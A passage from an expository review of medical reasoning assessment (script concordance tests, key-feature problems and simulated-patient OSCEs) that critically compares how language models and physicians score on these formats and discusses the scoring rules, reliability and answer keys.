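New evidence then arrives in steps, each pairing a finding, such as a laboratory result, with one of the diagnoses. The model marks from −2 to +2 how the finding affects that diagnosis, then ranks the whole list again. Almost all the cases have at least three steps and 78 have five, for a total of 787 items. Findings accumulate as they do with a real patient, whereas in an ordinary script concordance test examinees must disregard each finding before the next question. The labels are also clearer than in many human exams because every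 point describes a change, with +2 meaning that the evidence strongly increases the likelihood of the diagnosis.

The scoring differs as well. Two emergency physicians answered each item independently and a third settled their disagreements, so each item has a single consensus answer. Mehandru and colleagues measured agreement with it using linearly weighted kappa, which counts an answer two points away as twice as wrong as an answer one point away. On a five-point scale the formula reduces to

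kappa = 1 − (average distance from the physicians' answer / average distance expected by chance)

The distance expected by chance is the average distance after randomly shuffling the model's answers among the items. If a model is on average 0.4 points from the physicians and shuffled answers would be 1.2 points away, kappa is 1 − 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.67. A model that marked 0 throughout would get a kappa of zero, because shuffling identical answers changes nothing. Weighted kappa therefore removes the advantage of staying at the midpoint, though marking +2 where the physicians marked +1 still lowers a model's score.

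The researchers tested eight models and averaged kappa over the steps. They also recorded how often each model's final choice of diagnosis was right, and ran several variations of the test, which the later columns summarise.

| Model | Kappa | Kappa with a physician's rationale | Final diagnosis right, all evidence at once | Final diagnosis right, step by step | Non-zero updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
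| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 354 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 0.80 | 61.9% | 70.1% | 323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 61.3% | 63.4% | 418 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 0.76 | 62.4% | 64.2% | 737 |
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 0.81 | 58.8% | 65.5% | 429 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 56.2% | 62.4% | 374 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.76 | 53.6% | 68.0% | 318 |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 672 |

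Seven of the eight models have kappas between 0.65 and 0.69, and each estimate is uncertain by roughly 0.025 either way, so the test barely separates them. Only Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, scores clearly lower.

A correct final answer can hide errors in the steps that led to it. In an example from Mehandru and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the correct diagnosis after updating on new information in ways that the physicians judged wrong. It would have received full marks on a multiple-choice question asking for the same patient's diagnosis.

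### No gain from reasoning modes

The clearest evidence about the effect of reasoning comes from the two models that Mehandru and colleagues ran both with and without extended thinking. GPT-5.2 did equally well either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse at ranking diagnoses over the course of a case when thinking was on. The correlation between its ranking and the physicians' fell by 0.044, a small drop but one unlikely to be due to chance.

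Thinking mode did help GPT-5.2 on a separate task, where it used the patients' notes to predict whether an emergency patient went home, was admitted or left in some other way. Thinking raised its accuracy on this task from 64.8% to 71.5%, although it did not help the model update on new findings.

Mehandru and colleagues contrast this result with the study of 21 models from Mass General Brigham, in which reasoning models did significantly better on cases revealed in stages. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes that study's main score as a balance of accuracy across five domains, including differential diagnosis and choosing tests. The study's vignettes had fixed answer keys, and reasoning at length may help more when a question has a definite answer than when the task is to judge how much a finding matters. But the two studies also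 used different cases and models, and Mehandru and colleagues did not vary how much thinking each model could do, so more thinking might have helped.

Results in *Medmarks* also count against the idea that reasoning in general harms performance on this format. Warner and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at different levels of reasoning effort on a suite that includes McCoy's 750 questions. More effort improved results on nearly every dataset, and McCoy's is not one of the two exceptions they name. The reasoning versions of Mistral's Ministral models did worse than the ordinary versions on almost all datasets. A reasoning model can therefore do badly on script concordance questions because its training went badly overall, not because it has particular difficulty with uncertainty.

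*Medmarks* covers newer models than McCoy's study, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It ranks them by how often they beat other models across 19 tests, so a high rank is weak evidence of skill at script concordance. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first, although Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had one of the lowest scores in McCoy's study. Researchers would need to score the newer models by the same rule as o3's 67.8 to show whether the weakness persists.

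### What the physicians' rationales added

Mehandru and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail because they lack medical knowledge or because they update badly. In one variation, they gave the model the physician's written rationale for each step before it answered, which added no new facts about the patient. Kappa rose by between 0.10 and 0.18 for every model, and the final diagnosis also improved. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 70.1% of final diagnoses right without help, 85.6% with the current step's rationale, and 88.1% with the rationales for all the earlier steps too. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models are limited by how they structure and update their beliefs, not only by their access to medical knowledge.

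The gains are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the rationales sometimes reveal the answer. In one example, the rationale is that a clot in the lung does not usually cause abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis". A model could infer from this sentence alone that the mark should be negative and the clot should be ranked last. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may work partly by directing the model's attention to the most relevant diagnosis. They could separate the two effects by supplying rationales that explain the medicine without comparing the diagnoses.

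Even when given the physician's explanation, the models often chose a different rating from the physician's, and kappa stayed at or below 0.81. This may be because an explanation of why a finding matters does not always show whether it deserves +1 or +2. When the models were also given the rationales from earlier steps, kappa fell slightly for all eight, although their rankings of the diagnoses improved.

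Another variation was meant to measure knowledge alone. The model saw the patient summary, all the evidence and the list of diagnoses at once, and named the most likely one. If the models knew enough medicine but could not update properly on new evidence, they should have done better on this version than on the stepwise one. Of the eight models, all but Phi-4 did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got 53.6% right with everything at once and 68.0% step by step.

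With 194 cases, each percentage is uncertain by about seven points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance, though the direction was the same for seven models. The response formats also differed. In the version with all the evidence, the model could reply only with the name of a diagnosis. In the stepwise version, it wrote a short justification and a ranking at each step, and saw its previous ranking at the next. A model without a thinking mode could not reason before answering in the all-evidence version, so that version may underestimate its knowledge. But GPT-5.2 Thinking could reason privately in both versions and still scored eight points higher in the stepwise one.

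In either case, the baseline does not support the claim that knowledge is sufficient and updating is the weak point. It also fits poorly with another of the study's conclusions, that early mistakes compound as evidence accumulates. If errors compounded badly in the stronger models, those models should have gained from seeing all the evidence together. Accuracy does fall over successive steps, but the later steps include only the longer cases, which may be harder. Over the first three steps, which cover almost the same cases, accuracy falls from 73.2% to 70.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 68.0% to 54.4% for Phi-4, and hardly changes for o4-mini.

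### Two physicians who agree half the time

The two emergency physicians chose the same point on 52.6% of the items. On the rest, almost half the key, the consensus answer depended on a third physician. A traditional panel of 15 would have turned such disagreements into partial credit. Mehandru and colleagues used three physicians because the work is specialised and takes a long time, but three others might well have produced a different key.

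Mehandru and colleagues say that a model should agree with the physicians at least as well as the physicians agree with each other. They report exact agreement for the physicians and kappa for the models, but the physicians' exact agreement can be roughly converted to kappa. If people used all five points equally often, two random answers would be 1.6 points apart on average. If the physicians' disagreements were all by a single point, their answers would be 0.474 points apart on average, and their kappa would be about 0.70. If a quarter of the disagreements were by two points, kappa would be about 0.63. Kappa would be lower still if the answers were bunched together, since random answers would then be closer to each other. Most of the models, at 0.65 to 0.69, may therefore agree with the consensus about as closely as one physician agrees with another.

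The gap between physicians and models is clearer in their rankings of diagnoses at the end of a case. The two physicians' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with each other, while the models' correlations with the consensus ranged from 0.44 for Phi-4 to 0.63 for GPT-5.2. This is better evidence of a shortfall than the kappas, because the same measure applies to people and models and does not depend on how anyone uses a five-point scale. The comparison may slightly favour the models, since a consensus is usually easier to agree with than one person's opinion.

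### Too few zeros or too many

The last column of the table seems to contradict McCoy and colleagues, who found that models failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. If each of the 787 items counts once, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a diagnosis up or down on only 40% of them, GPT-5.2 on 45% and o4-mini on 55%. Mehandru and colleagues interpret a low count as a sign that a model tends to avoid claims about direction.

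DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, so the difference cannot come entirely from the choice of models. It gave 374 non-zero updates in *ER-Reason*, about 48% of the items. The instructions may explain part of the difference. *ER-Reason* reserves 0 for evidence that "does not meaningfully change" the likelihood, so a model may use 0 for weak findings as well as irrelevant ones. Evidence also accumulates in *ER-Reason*, so a finding that repeats what is already known may deserve 0, even if it would have changed the likelihood had it come first.

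The two results are also compatible. A model can use the midpoint often and still exaggerate if it marks 0 on half the items and −2 or +2 on the rest. Counting non-zero updates does not distinguish weak updates from strong ones, and it can show that a model uses 0 too often only if the physicians' proportion of zeros is available for comparison.

Thinking affected these counts differently in the two models tested with and without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's non-zero updates rose from 418 to 737, almost every item, while GPT-5.2's fell from 354 to 323. The direction of Claude's updates matched the direction in which it moved the diagnosis in its own rankings 97% of the time without thinking and 87% with thinking, the lowest figure of the eight models. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning may make a model update in one direction or the other more often without making it more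 consistent. Their data support this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.2 made fewer non-zero updates with thinking and was consistent 98.5% of the time. Whether a model overstates what a finding means seems to depend on the model and on the wording of the scale, so a finding of overconfidence on one set of questions should not be extended to language models in general.

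## Key-feature problems and the critical steps in a case

In a key-feature problem, examinees read a vignette and state what they would diagnose, ask, order or prescribe. There is no rating scale, so they never have to choose between "more likely" and "much more likely". Georges Bordage and Gordon Page developed the format in the 1980s, and the Medical Council of Canada adopted it for the national qualifying exam in 1992, replacing patient management problems. Bordage later co-wrote the 2013 critique of aggregate scoring.

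### Which steps count

The council's manual for question writers, *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012), defines a key feature as an essential step in resolving a problem, a step where examinees are most likely to make mistakes, or a difficult part of recognising or managing the problem in practice. Only key features earn marks. For a patient with knee pain, examiners might score only whether a student thinks of septic arthritis, a joint infection that new doctors tend to miss. A student who lists it gets the full mark. Other diagnoses add nothing, however sensible, because the council regards them as noise that would obscure performance on the key feature.

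The format is a response to case specificity. Because each case is cut down to two or three decisions, an exam can fit 30 to 40 cases into half a day, compared with 10 to 12 patient management problems.

Key features are specific to a kind of patient, not to a disease. The critical steps for a diabetic in a coma differ from those for a tired teenager with undiagnosed diabetes. They also depend on who is taking the exam, since a step that a graduating student gets wrong may be routine for a senior resident.

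### Building a problem

The council's main example is bleeding in the last three months of pregnancy. The writer takes the problem from the council's list of what graduates should be able to handle, then chooses the age group (adult), the situation (a life-threatening event) and the place (an emergency department). The place matters because a family doctor's office lacks a hospital's scanners and specialists.

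A committee then decides on the critical steps. Painless bleeding at this stage suggests placenta previa, in which the placenta lies so low in the uterus that it covers or borders the cervix, and an examining finger can tear it. The committee chose four key features:

1. Consider placenta previa as the leading diagnosis.
2. Avoid a pelvic examination, because it may cause fatal bleeding.
3. Avoid sending the patient home.
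4. Order a pelvic ultrasound to find out where the placenta is.

Committees usually choose the critical steps first and write the vignette and questions at a later meeting, so that the choice of steps doesn't depend on what is easy to ask. In this vignette, a 24-year-old woman who is 31 weeks pregnant has had bright red bleeding for two hours. She has no pain, her uterus is soft, and the baby's heart rate is normal. The council tells writers to describe findings in everyday words, such as "coughing up blood" instead of "hemoptysis". It cites Eva and colleagues, who found that weaker candidates do better when a vignette uses medical terms, presumably because the term points to the answer.

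In the first question, the candidate writes in the leading diagnosis. In the second, she chooses what to do immediately from an alphabetical menu of 16 options. The council prefers write-in answers for diagnoses and treatments. It prefers menus for tests and for questions to the patient, because candidates can phrase the same question in so many ways that marking becomes difficult. Menus usually have 15 to 20 options, and writers can find tempting wrong ones by testing the question in write-in form and collecting the mistakes.

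Each question limits the number of answers. Some ask for only one and some for up to a stated number. Others, including the menu question here, tell candidates to choose "as many as are appropriate" but have a hidden limit, in this case six. The limit is meant to catch candidates who ask for everything, a habit that patient management problems rewarded.

Candidates lose the mark if they choose certain answers, whatever else they choose. The council applies this rule only to harmful actions that nobody else would prevent. It covers a harmful pelvic examination, because the doctor who decides on it also carries it out, but not an unnecessary angiogram, because a radiologist would cancel the order.

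### Four students and one patient

Each key feature is worth one point, and the case score is the average. Suppose four students answer the two questions.

| Student | Diagnosis | Choices from the menu | Points for features 1 to 4 | Case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Placenta previa | Blood count, blood for transfusion, intravenous line, pelvic ultrasound | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| B | Placenta previa | The same four and a pelvic examination | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
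| C | Placenta previa | The same four, two clotting tests and a swab for bacteria | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| D | Wrong | Blood count only | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |

Student B could have killed the patient and still scores 0.75. Student C made the diagnosis and ordered the right scan, but lost three points because her seventh choice exceeded the hidden limit. She scores half as much as student D, who missed the diagnosis and didn't order the scan, but earned two points for things he did not do. Features that reward avoiding an action also reward doing nothing, much as script concordance tests can reward marking 0 throughout.

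A multiple-choice question on the best next step for the same woman might offer rupturing the membranes, a CT scan, discharge, a pelvic examination and a pelvic ultrasound. Students A, B and C would all choose the ultrasound and get full marks. Their answers would not show that Student B also intended to examine her, because the question allows only one answer. A second multiple-choice question could ask which action to avoid, but students would then know that one of the options is dangerous.

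The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners' *Exam report 2026.1 KFP* (2026) describes a case in which many candidates made such a mistake. A 68-year-old man was having a heart attack in a family doctor's clinic, and candidates had to choose four actions. Most correctly chose aspirin, pain relief and an ambulance, but a large number also chose glyceryl trinitrate, a common spray for chest pain. The vignette mentioned that he regularly took a drug for erectile dysfunction, and the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Many of these candidates would probably have answered correctly if asked only for the single best action.

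The college also tells candidates that "all information in the stem is given for a reason", and the Canadian council asks writers to leave out useless information. Key-feature problems therefore have the same weakness as multiple-choice vignettes, which is that mentioning the drug hints that it matters.

### Evidence from human examinees

The best evidence for the format concerns its content. In 1995 Bordage and colleagues asked 99 physicians who ran student placements across Canada and were not on the exam committee to review 59 of its problems. They endorsed 92% of the committee's key features. Given only the problem, the patient's age and the clinical situation, they came up with 94% of the committee's features themselves. Doctors seem to agree more about which steps matter than about how much a finding should change confidence in a hypothesis, since the two physicians who wrote the answer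 key for *ER-Reason* agreed on only about half of the items. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and agreement about the steps does not show that the exam scores measure decision-making.

In 2018 the two inventors of the format reviewed the wider evidence. They found 457 publications that mentioned key features and cited 164, leaving out the rest because they were redundant or only mentioned the idea. They concluded that the evidence supported using the format to assess clinical decisions at every level of training. They noted gaps, including a shortage of factor analyses and of studies of the exam's consequences. An independent team might have judged the same studies less favourably.

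Few exams have been checked against what happens in practice. The council claims that key-feature scores are the best predictor of later complaints to regulators about a doctor, citing a 2007 study by Tamblyn and colleagues. Complaints are closer to patient care than scores on another exam are, but they also depend on a doctor's manner and on how willing patients are to complain.

Reliability is more modest, at about 0.70 for a 32-case exam lasting three and a half hours, according to the council's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases*. By the formula for alpha, the average correlation between two cases is then about 0.07, only slightly above the 0.05 assumed earlier for multiple-choice questions. But a key-feature case takes about six and a half minutes, compared with about one minute for a multiple-choice question.

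The council estimates that 45 to 50 cases would raise reliability to 0.80. Starting from exactly 0.70, the formula gives 55 cases, or about six hours. The council's estimate would be right if the starting reliability were 0.72 to 0.74, which it may have rounded down to 0.70. Either way, a short key-feature exam is too unreliable for licensing decisions.

A German comparison from 2017 is more encouraging. Researchers gave students on clinical placements both long-menu key-feature problems, where the student finds an answer in a very long list, and single-best-answer questions with detailed vignettes. Reliability per hour of testing was 0.84 for the key-feature problems and 0.79 for the single-best-answer questions, which would need about 40% more testing time to be as reliable. The key-feature scores also correlated more strongly with scores on a practical exam (0.54 compared with 0.41). If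 both exams lasted an hour, the difference in reliability would explain only about a tenth of the difference in correlation.

The German reliability of 0.84 in an hour is much higher than the figure of about 0.40 that the same formula gives for one hour of the Canadian exam. An exam on a single placement covers less medicine than a national licensing exam, so its cases are probably more alike. The comparison between the two German formats is more informative than the size of either figure.

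### Why examiners have gone back to multiple choice

The Medical Council of Canada, which made the key-feature format famous, no longer uses it in its main exam. In *Changes to the MCCQE Part I in 2025* (2023), the council announced that it would remove the exam's 38 key-feature cases in April 2025. *Update from the MCC on upcoming activities* (2024) describes the replacement as 230 multiple-choice questions, with the appointment cut from 9 hours to 6.5. According to *Changes to the TDM Examination in 2026* (2025), the council also planned to move a separate exam on choosing treatments, for doctors trained abroad, to multiple choice in January 2026.

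The council's stated reasons were a shorter exam, more time per question and faster results. It reported no new evidence against key-feature problems and said multiple-choice questions would continue to assess decision-making. Yet its guidelines cite research showing that write-in questions identify weak candidates better than menus do, especially near the pass mark.

The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP) dropped short-answer questions from its Key Feature Problem (KFP) exam after feedback from trainees but kept the exam's name, according to AusDoc's *RACGP reveals first exam pass rates of revamped KFP without short-answer questions*. The old exam had 26 scenarios with three or four questions each. The new one has 70 scenarios with one question each, answered from a list.

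| | Last exam with written answers | Early 2026 exam, answers from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 900 | 1,127 |
| Average score | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| Reliability | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Passed the knowledge test but failed this exam | 39 of 581 | 31 of 846 |

The figures for the older exam come from the RACGP's *Exam report 2025.1 KFP* (2025). Case specificity implies that reliability should rise with more patients, but it fell although the number of patients almost tripled. The older exam's written answers may have separated strong and weak candidates better. The Australian college may also have overstated that exam's reliability by treating its 80 to 100 questions as independent items. A candidate who misjudges a patient tends to lose marks on several questions about that patient, which is why the Canadian council insists on calculating reliability from case scores.

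The table's last row is relevant to whether the key-feature format measures anything that a knowledge test misses. In both years, more than 93% of the candidates who passed the college's separate test of applied knowledge also passed the key-feature exam. The two exams could still measure different skills, since well-prepared candidates may do well on both and pass-or-fail results hide smaller differences. But dropping the key-feature exam would have changed the overall outcome for few candidates.

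Key-feature problems also take a lot of work to write. Abdullah's *Writing Effective Clinical Decision Making Questions Using the 'Key Feature' Approach*, a guide for teachers at the University of Toronto, warns that good ones are hard to produce and recommends working in pairs, trying questions out and replacing cases often. In Canada, setting the pass mark took a committee about half an hour per problem, or 16 hours for 32 cases. Mistakes can still get through. One version of the council's answer key for the bleeding case lists option 9 as dangerous, intending a monitor attached to the baby's scalp, but option 9 on the menu is a clotting test. A careful student could lose a mark for ordering it.

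The scoring key also cannot represent disagreement among experts. The bleeding case gives no credit for an ultrasound with a vaginal probe, although many obstetricians now prefer it for finding a low placenta. A reference panel would probably disagree on this, and aggregate scoring would give both answers some credit. Abdullah advises exam writers to avoid "controversial or debatable answers", so key-feature exams, like multiple-choice exams, tend to leave out cases on which good clinicians differ.

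### The nearest tests for models

No study seems to have given a language model a full key-feature exam and scored its answers with the exam's own key. Stanford researchers came close in 2023, when they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 14 cases from their students' clinical reasoning exams. Each case unfolded in stages and had two to seven free-response questions, but these covered several reasoning skills, not only the critical steps.

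A full key-feature exam could reveal things about models that other formats miss, because it limits the number of answers and penalises dangerous ones. But because the limit is hidden, a low score could be hard to interpret. Models often write long answers, and one that listed ten steps for the bleeding woman would lose three of the four points. It might be unable to prioritise, or it might just tend to write at length. Researchers could tell which by running the exam twice, once with the limit hidden and once with it stated.

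Two benchmarks from 2026 resemble key-feature problems in asking for decisions at particular points in a patient's care. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) presents 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, 1,586 from US guidelines and 419 from published case reports of colorectal cancer. For 42% of the decisions, none of the nine models gave the right answer. On 3% to 9% of the items, a model named the correct next step in its reasoning and then chose something else.

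Those contradictions are the more interesting result, because a model that names the right step evidently has the knowledge. The 42% is harder to interpret, because the decisions that every model gets wrong will include any with a faulty answer key, as the audit of multiple-choice benchmarks suggested. A case report also records what one team did, and other treatments may have been reasonable.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that ten recent models averaged 0.976 on clinical safety, 0.543 on clinical reasoning and 0.236 on evidence-based decisions. It also splits realistic scenarios into stages. The models averaged 0.770 at identifying the relevant clinical information, but only 0.165 at matching the case to evidence and 0.160 at making a recommendation. The best model at recommendations, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.246.

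These models were much more reliable at finding the important facts than at turning them into a recommendation. A multiple-choice question gives credit only for the final choice, so it cannot show where in the process a model went wrong. A strict marking scheme can fail a recommendation that is sound but incomplete, so the low scores do not necessarily mean that five out of six recommendations would harm a patient.

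### Incomplete lists and wrong lists

The method of counting failures is central to *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a Mass General Brigham study of 21 models. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and each worked through all 29 MSD Manual cases three times. At each stage, such as differential diagnosis, testing or management, the models had to give all the answers that applied.

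Medical students marked the responses. The failure rate for differential diagnosis was often above 80%, but an answer counted as a failure if it missed any correct option or included any incorrect one. The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and their accuracy on differential diagnosis was only about 8 percentage points lower than on choosing which tests to order. Both results are possible only if the accuracy figure includes partial credit for imperfect lists, so most of the failed lists were probably largely correct.

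Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate cannot show this, because it also counts the opposite mistake of listing one diagnosis too many. Counting omissions and additions separately would test the claim. A key-feature exam would also test whether the missing diagnosis mattered. If a model leaves only a minor condition out of a list of six that includes a blood clot in the lung, it fails by the study's rule, but it would get full marks on a key-feature exam if the clot were the key feature.

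The study also introduces a summary score, PrIME-LLM, intended to reward models that are good at all five kinds of question. Rao and colleagues plot the five accuracies as the corners of a pentagon and divide its area by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are a, b, c, d and e, in order around the pentagon, this works out as

score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

A model with an accuracy of 0.9 on all five kinds of question scores 0.81. A model with perfect accuracy on four kinds and 0.5 on the fifth has the same average accuracy and scores 0.80. The score is therefore close to the square of the average accuracy and hardly penalises uneven performance. Squaring turns the range of 0.81–0.90 into about 0.66–0.81, which explains most of the wider separation between models. Rao and colleagues present that separation as evidence that ordinary accuracy hides important differences. The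 two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

Reasoning models averaged 0.76 on the summary score and the other models averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a difference of about 5 points in accuracy. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so some models could probably have done better. The cases are public, and only one person marked each answer.

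In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, an earlier study by the same group, ChatGPT answered 71.7% of the questions in 36 MSD cases correctly. It got 76.9% of final diagnoses right and did worst on differential diagnosis. All 21 models in the later study got more than 90% of final diagnoses right, but differential diagnosis was still the weakest stage. Mass General Brigham concluded more broadly in its announcement that off-the-shelf models are not ready for unsupervised clinical use.

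### Physicians as the yardstick

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which appeared in *Science*. They ran six experiments, mostly with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and compared its performance with that of physicians. McCoy, who led the script concordance study, was one of the researchers.

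| Task | Cases | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write up the reasoning: perfect scores | 20 | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (attending physicians), 16 of 72 (residents) |
| Manage a patient: median score | 5 | 89% | 34%, or 41% with help from GPT-4 |
| Diagnose unpublished vignettes: median score | 6 | 97% | 74%, or 76% with help from GPT-4 |
| Emergency patients, on arrival: diagnosis in the list | 76 | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
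| The same patients, after seeing an emergency doctor | 76 | 72.4% | 61.8% and 52.6% |
| The same patients, on admission | 76 | 81.6% | 78.9% and 69.7% |

The model also included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some of these published cases may have been in its training data, but its accuracy did not differ significantly between cases published before and after that data ended.

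The management cases most resemble key-feature problems. They describe real patients and are followed by questions about the next steps, and 25 experts agreed on the scoring. The model's lead of 48 points over physicians with ordinary resources is very large. Answer length may explain part of it, because a long answer can collect points for every sensible action, as happened with patient management problems. The physicians' median was 34%, so the experts' scheme probably credits much more than doctors normally write down. But GPT-4 also writes long answers and scored only 42%, so length alone doesn't explain the lead. The small number of cases is a bigger problem, because even for human examinees, scores on five cases are a poor guide to scores on others.

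Another measure resembles a key feature more closely. For some of the written-reasoning cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared in the first list. The model's median was 92%, not significantly better than that of GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. The model gave only 18 responses, so the comparison could have missed a real advantage. The model's lead on the six unpublished vignettes was also not quite statistically significant. The paper's statement that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments is therefore too strong.

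The emergency cases are more convincing because they used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital. The model o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine each gave up to five diagnoses at three points in the patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely tell. On arrival, o1 had the diagnosis or something very close to it for 51 patients, and the two physicians for 42 and 38. By admission the counts were 62, 60 and 53, and the differences were no longer significant.

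The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, which adds noise but should not favour either side. The physicians worked from text alone. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that emergency doctors mostly decide who needs admission and what to do immediately, and that naming the disease can often wait.

The probability questions directly address the ambiguity in script concordance tests. For five primary care cases, 553 clinicians had estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result, and experts had set reference values from published research. The model did about as well as GPT-4 and was clearly better only at estimating the chance of heart disease after a test. Training in reasoning seems to have added little to the skill of weighing a finding, as with the thinking modes in *ER-Reason*. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's, partly because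 they came from hundreds of different people, while each model's estimates were repeated answers from the same system.

### Two verdicts on diagnostic reasoning

Rao and colleagues conclude that models "remain limited in early diagnostic reasoning", while Brodeur and colleagues conclude that they have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since both groups tested o1 and Rao and colleagues also tested several newer models.

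The scoring rules explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Brodeur and colleagues counted an emergency list as a success if one of its five diagnoses was right or very close. Rao and colleagues required every diagnosis in the key and no others. A list containing the true disease and three of the five other expected conditions would succeed in the first study and fail in the second. But a list with the right diagnosis and four absurd ones would also succeed in the first study. Rao and colleagues' failure rate, meanwhile, counts missing a minor condition the same as missing a deadly one.

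The studies also used different standards of comparison. Rao and colleagues compared the models with a perfect answer, so their results cannot show whether doctors would have failed less often. The emergency cases suggest that the early stages are hard for physicians too. Between arrival and admission, o1's accuracy rose by about 15 points and the physicians' by 24 and 20. A gap between early and late accuracy is therefore not evidence for Rao and colleagues' claim that models handle information differently from physicians. But Brodeur and colleagues did not measure whether the model's lists were complete, so they have not shown that models are good at keeping the right alternatives under consideration.

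The two papers agree more in their practical recommendations than in their verdicts. Rao and colleagues want clinicians to supervise models and limit them to tasks with little uncertainty, and Brodeur and colleagues call for trials with real patients before hospitals rely on them. A model can be better than two internists at naming an emergency patient's disease and still leave a dangerous alternative off its list. Scoring the same lists with a key-feature key, which gives credit only for the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, would show how often that happens.

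## Simulated patients and the clinical performance exam

Script concordance tests and key-feature problems both give the examinee the patient's findings in writing. An examinee who meets a simulated patient learns only what she finds out by questioning and examining the patient. Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced the method in 1963, when he trained an artist's model to play a paralysed woman with multiple sclerosis. Every student could examine the same "patient", who could report afterwards what each had done. Simulated patients, whom North American examiners usually call standardized patients, later became central to the OSCE.

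### The circuit

Examiners used to test clinical skills on real patients from the wards. The results were unfair because students saw different patients, some much easier than others, and had different examiners. The US National Board of Medical Examiners used real patients in its first exam, in 1916. According to *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021), studies in the late 1950s found that the marks depended more on the examiner than on the examinee. The board dropped the bedside exam in 1964.

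Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow published a preliminary report on a structured alternative in 1975. Gleeson (2026) recalls in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* how he and Harden developed it at the University of Dundee. In June 1977, more than 100 final-year students took a 20-station surgery exam in one morning, in two runs across three wards. The name OSCE came from Gleeson's diploma dissertation and first appeared in print in 1979.

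In a circuit of 20 stations, 20 students start at once, each at a different station, and move on when a bell rings. By the end they have all faced the same 20 problems and the same 20 examiners. A harsh examiner therefore marks only a twentieth of each student's exam and is equally harsh to everyone on the circuit. But a large class needs several circuits with different examiners, so a student's score still depends partly on which examiners they get.

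*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) describes Canada's national exam in the mid-1990s, which had 20 cases. Candidates spent 5 or 10 minutes per case with a simulated patient while a physician filled in a checklist. They then answered written questions about the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The US version had 12 encounters of 15 minutes each.

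### A chest-pain station

A typical ten-minute station might have an actor play a 60-year-old man with chest pain. The actor follows a script that specifies what to volunteer and what to reveal only when asked. He cannot fake the patient's blood pressure, so if the examinee measures it, the examiner hands over a card with the reading.

| What the examinee does | What she learns |
|---|---|
| Asks what brought him in | "A terrible pain in my chest. Is it my heart?" |
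| Asks about other illnesses | He has high blood pressure |
| Asks whether he takes his tablets | He stopped two months ago |
| Asks how the pain began | It came on in an instant, at full strength |
| Asks whether it has moved | It is now between his shoulder blades |
| Measures blood pressure in one arm | 168/94 |
| Measures it in the other arm too | 126/78 |

The man has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The blood-thinning drugs given for a heart attack could kill him. A written vignette would have to include the sudden onset, the back pain and the unequal blood pressures, and anyone who had studied for the exam would recognise the diagnosis from that combination.

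At the station, the examinee has to choose questions that bring out these facts. After two minutes she may know that the patient has chest pain and high blood pressure, both of which fit a heart attack. She has to notice without prompting that she doesn't know how the pain began or whether it has moved, and an examinee prone to premature closure will not notice.

She also has to decide when to stop gathering information. Once she has found unequal pressures, more questions about his diet only delay the scan he needs. An OSCE tests this decision poorly, because the station usually lasts until the bell and checklists give no marks for finishing early.

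Many exams then require the student to write a short note. *Applying a validated scoring rubric to pre-clerkship medical students' standardized patient notes* describes a template that covers the history, the examination, a ranked differential diagnosis with reasons, and a plan for tests. Comparing the note with the checklist helps locate a mistake. If dissection is missing from the student's differential, the checklist shows whether she never asked if the pain had moved, or asked but missed what the answer meant.

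### Checklists, global ratings and pass marks

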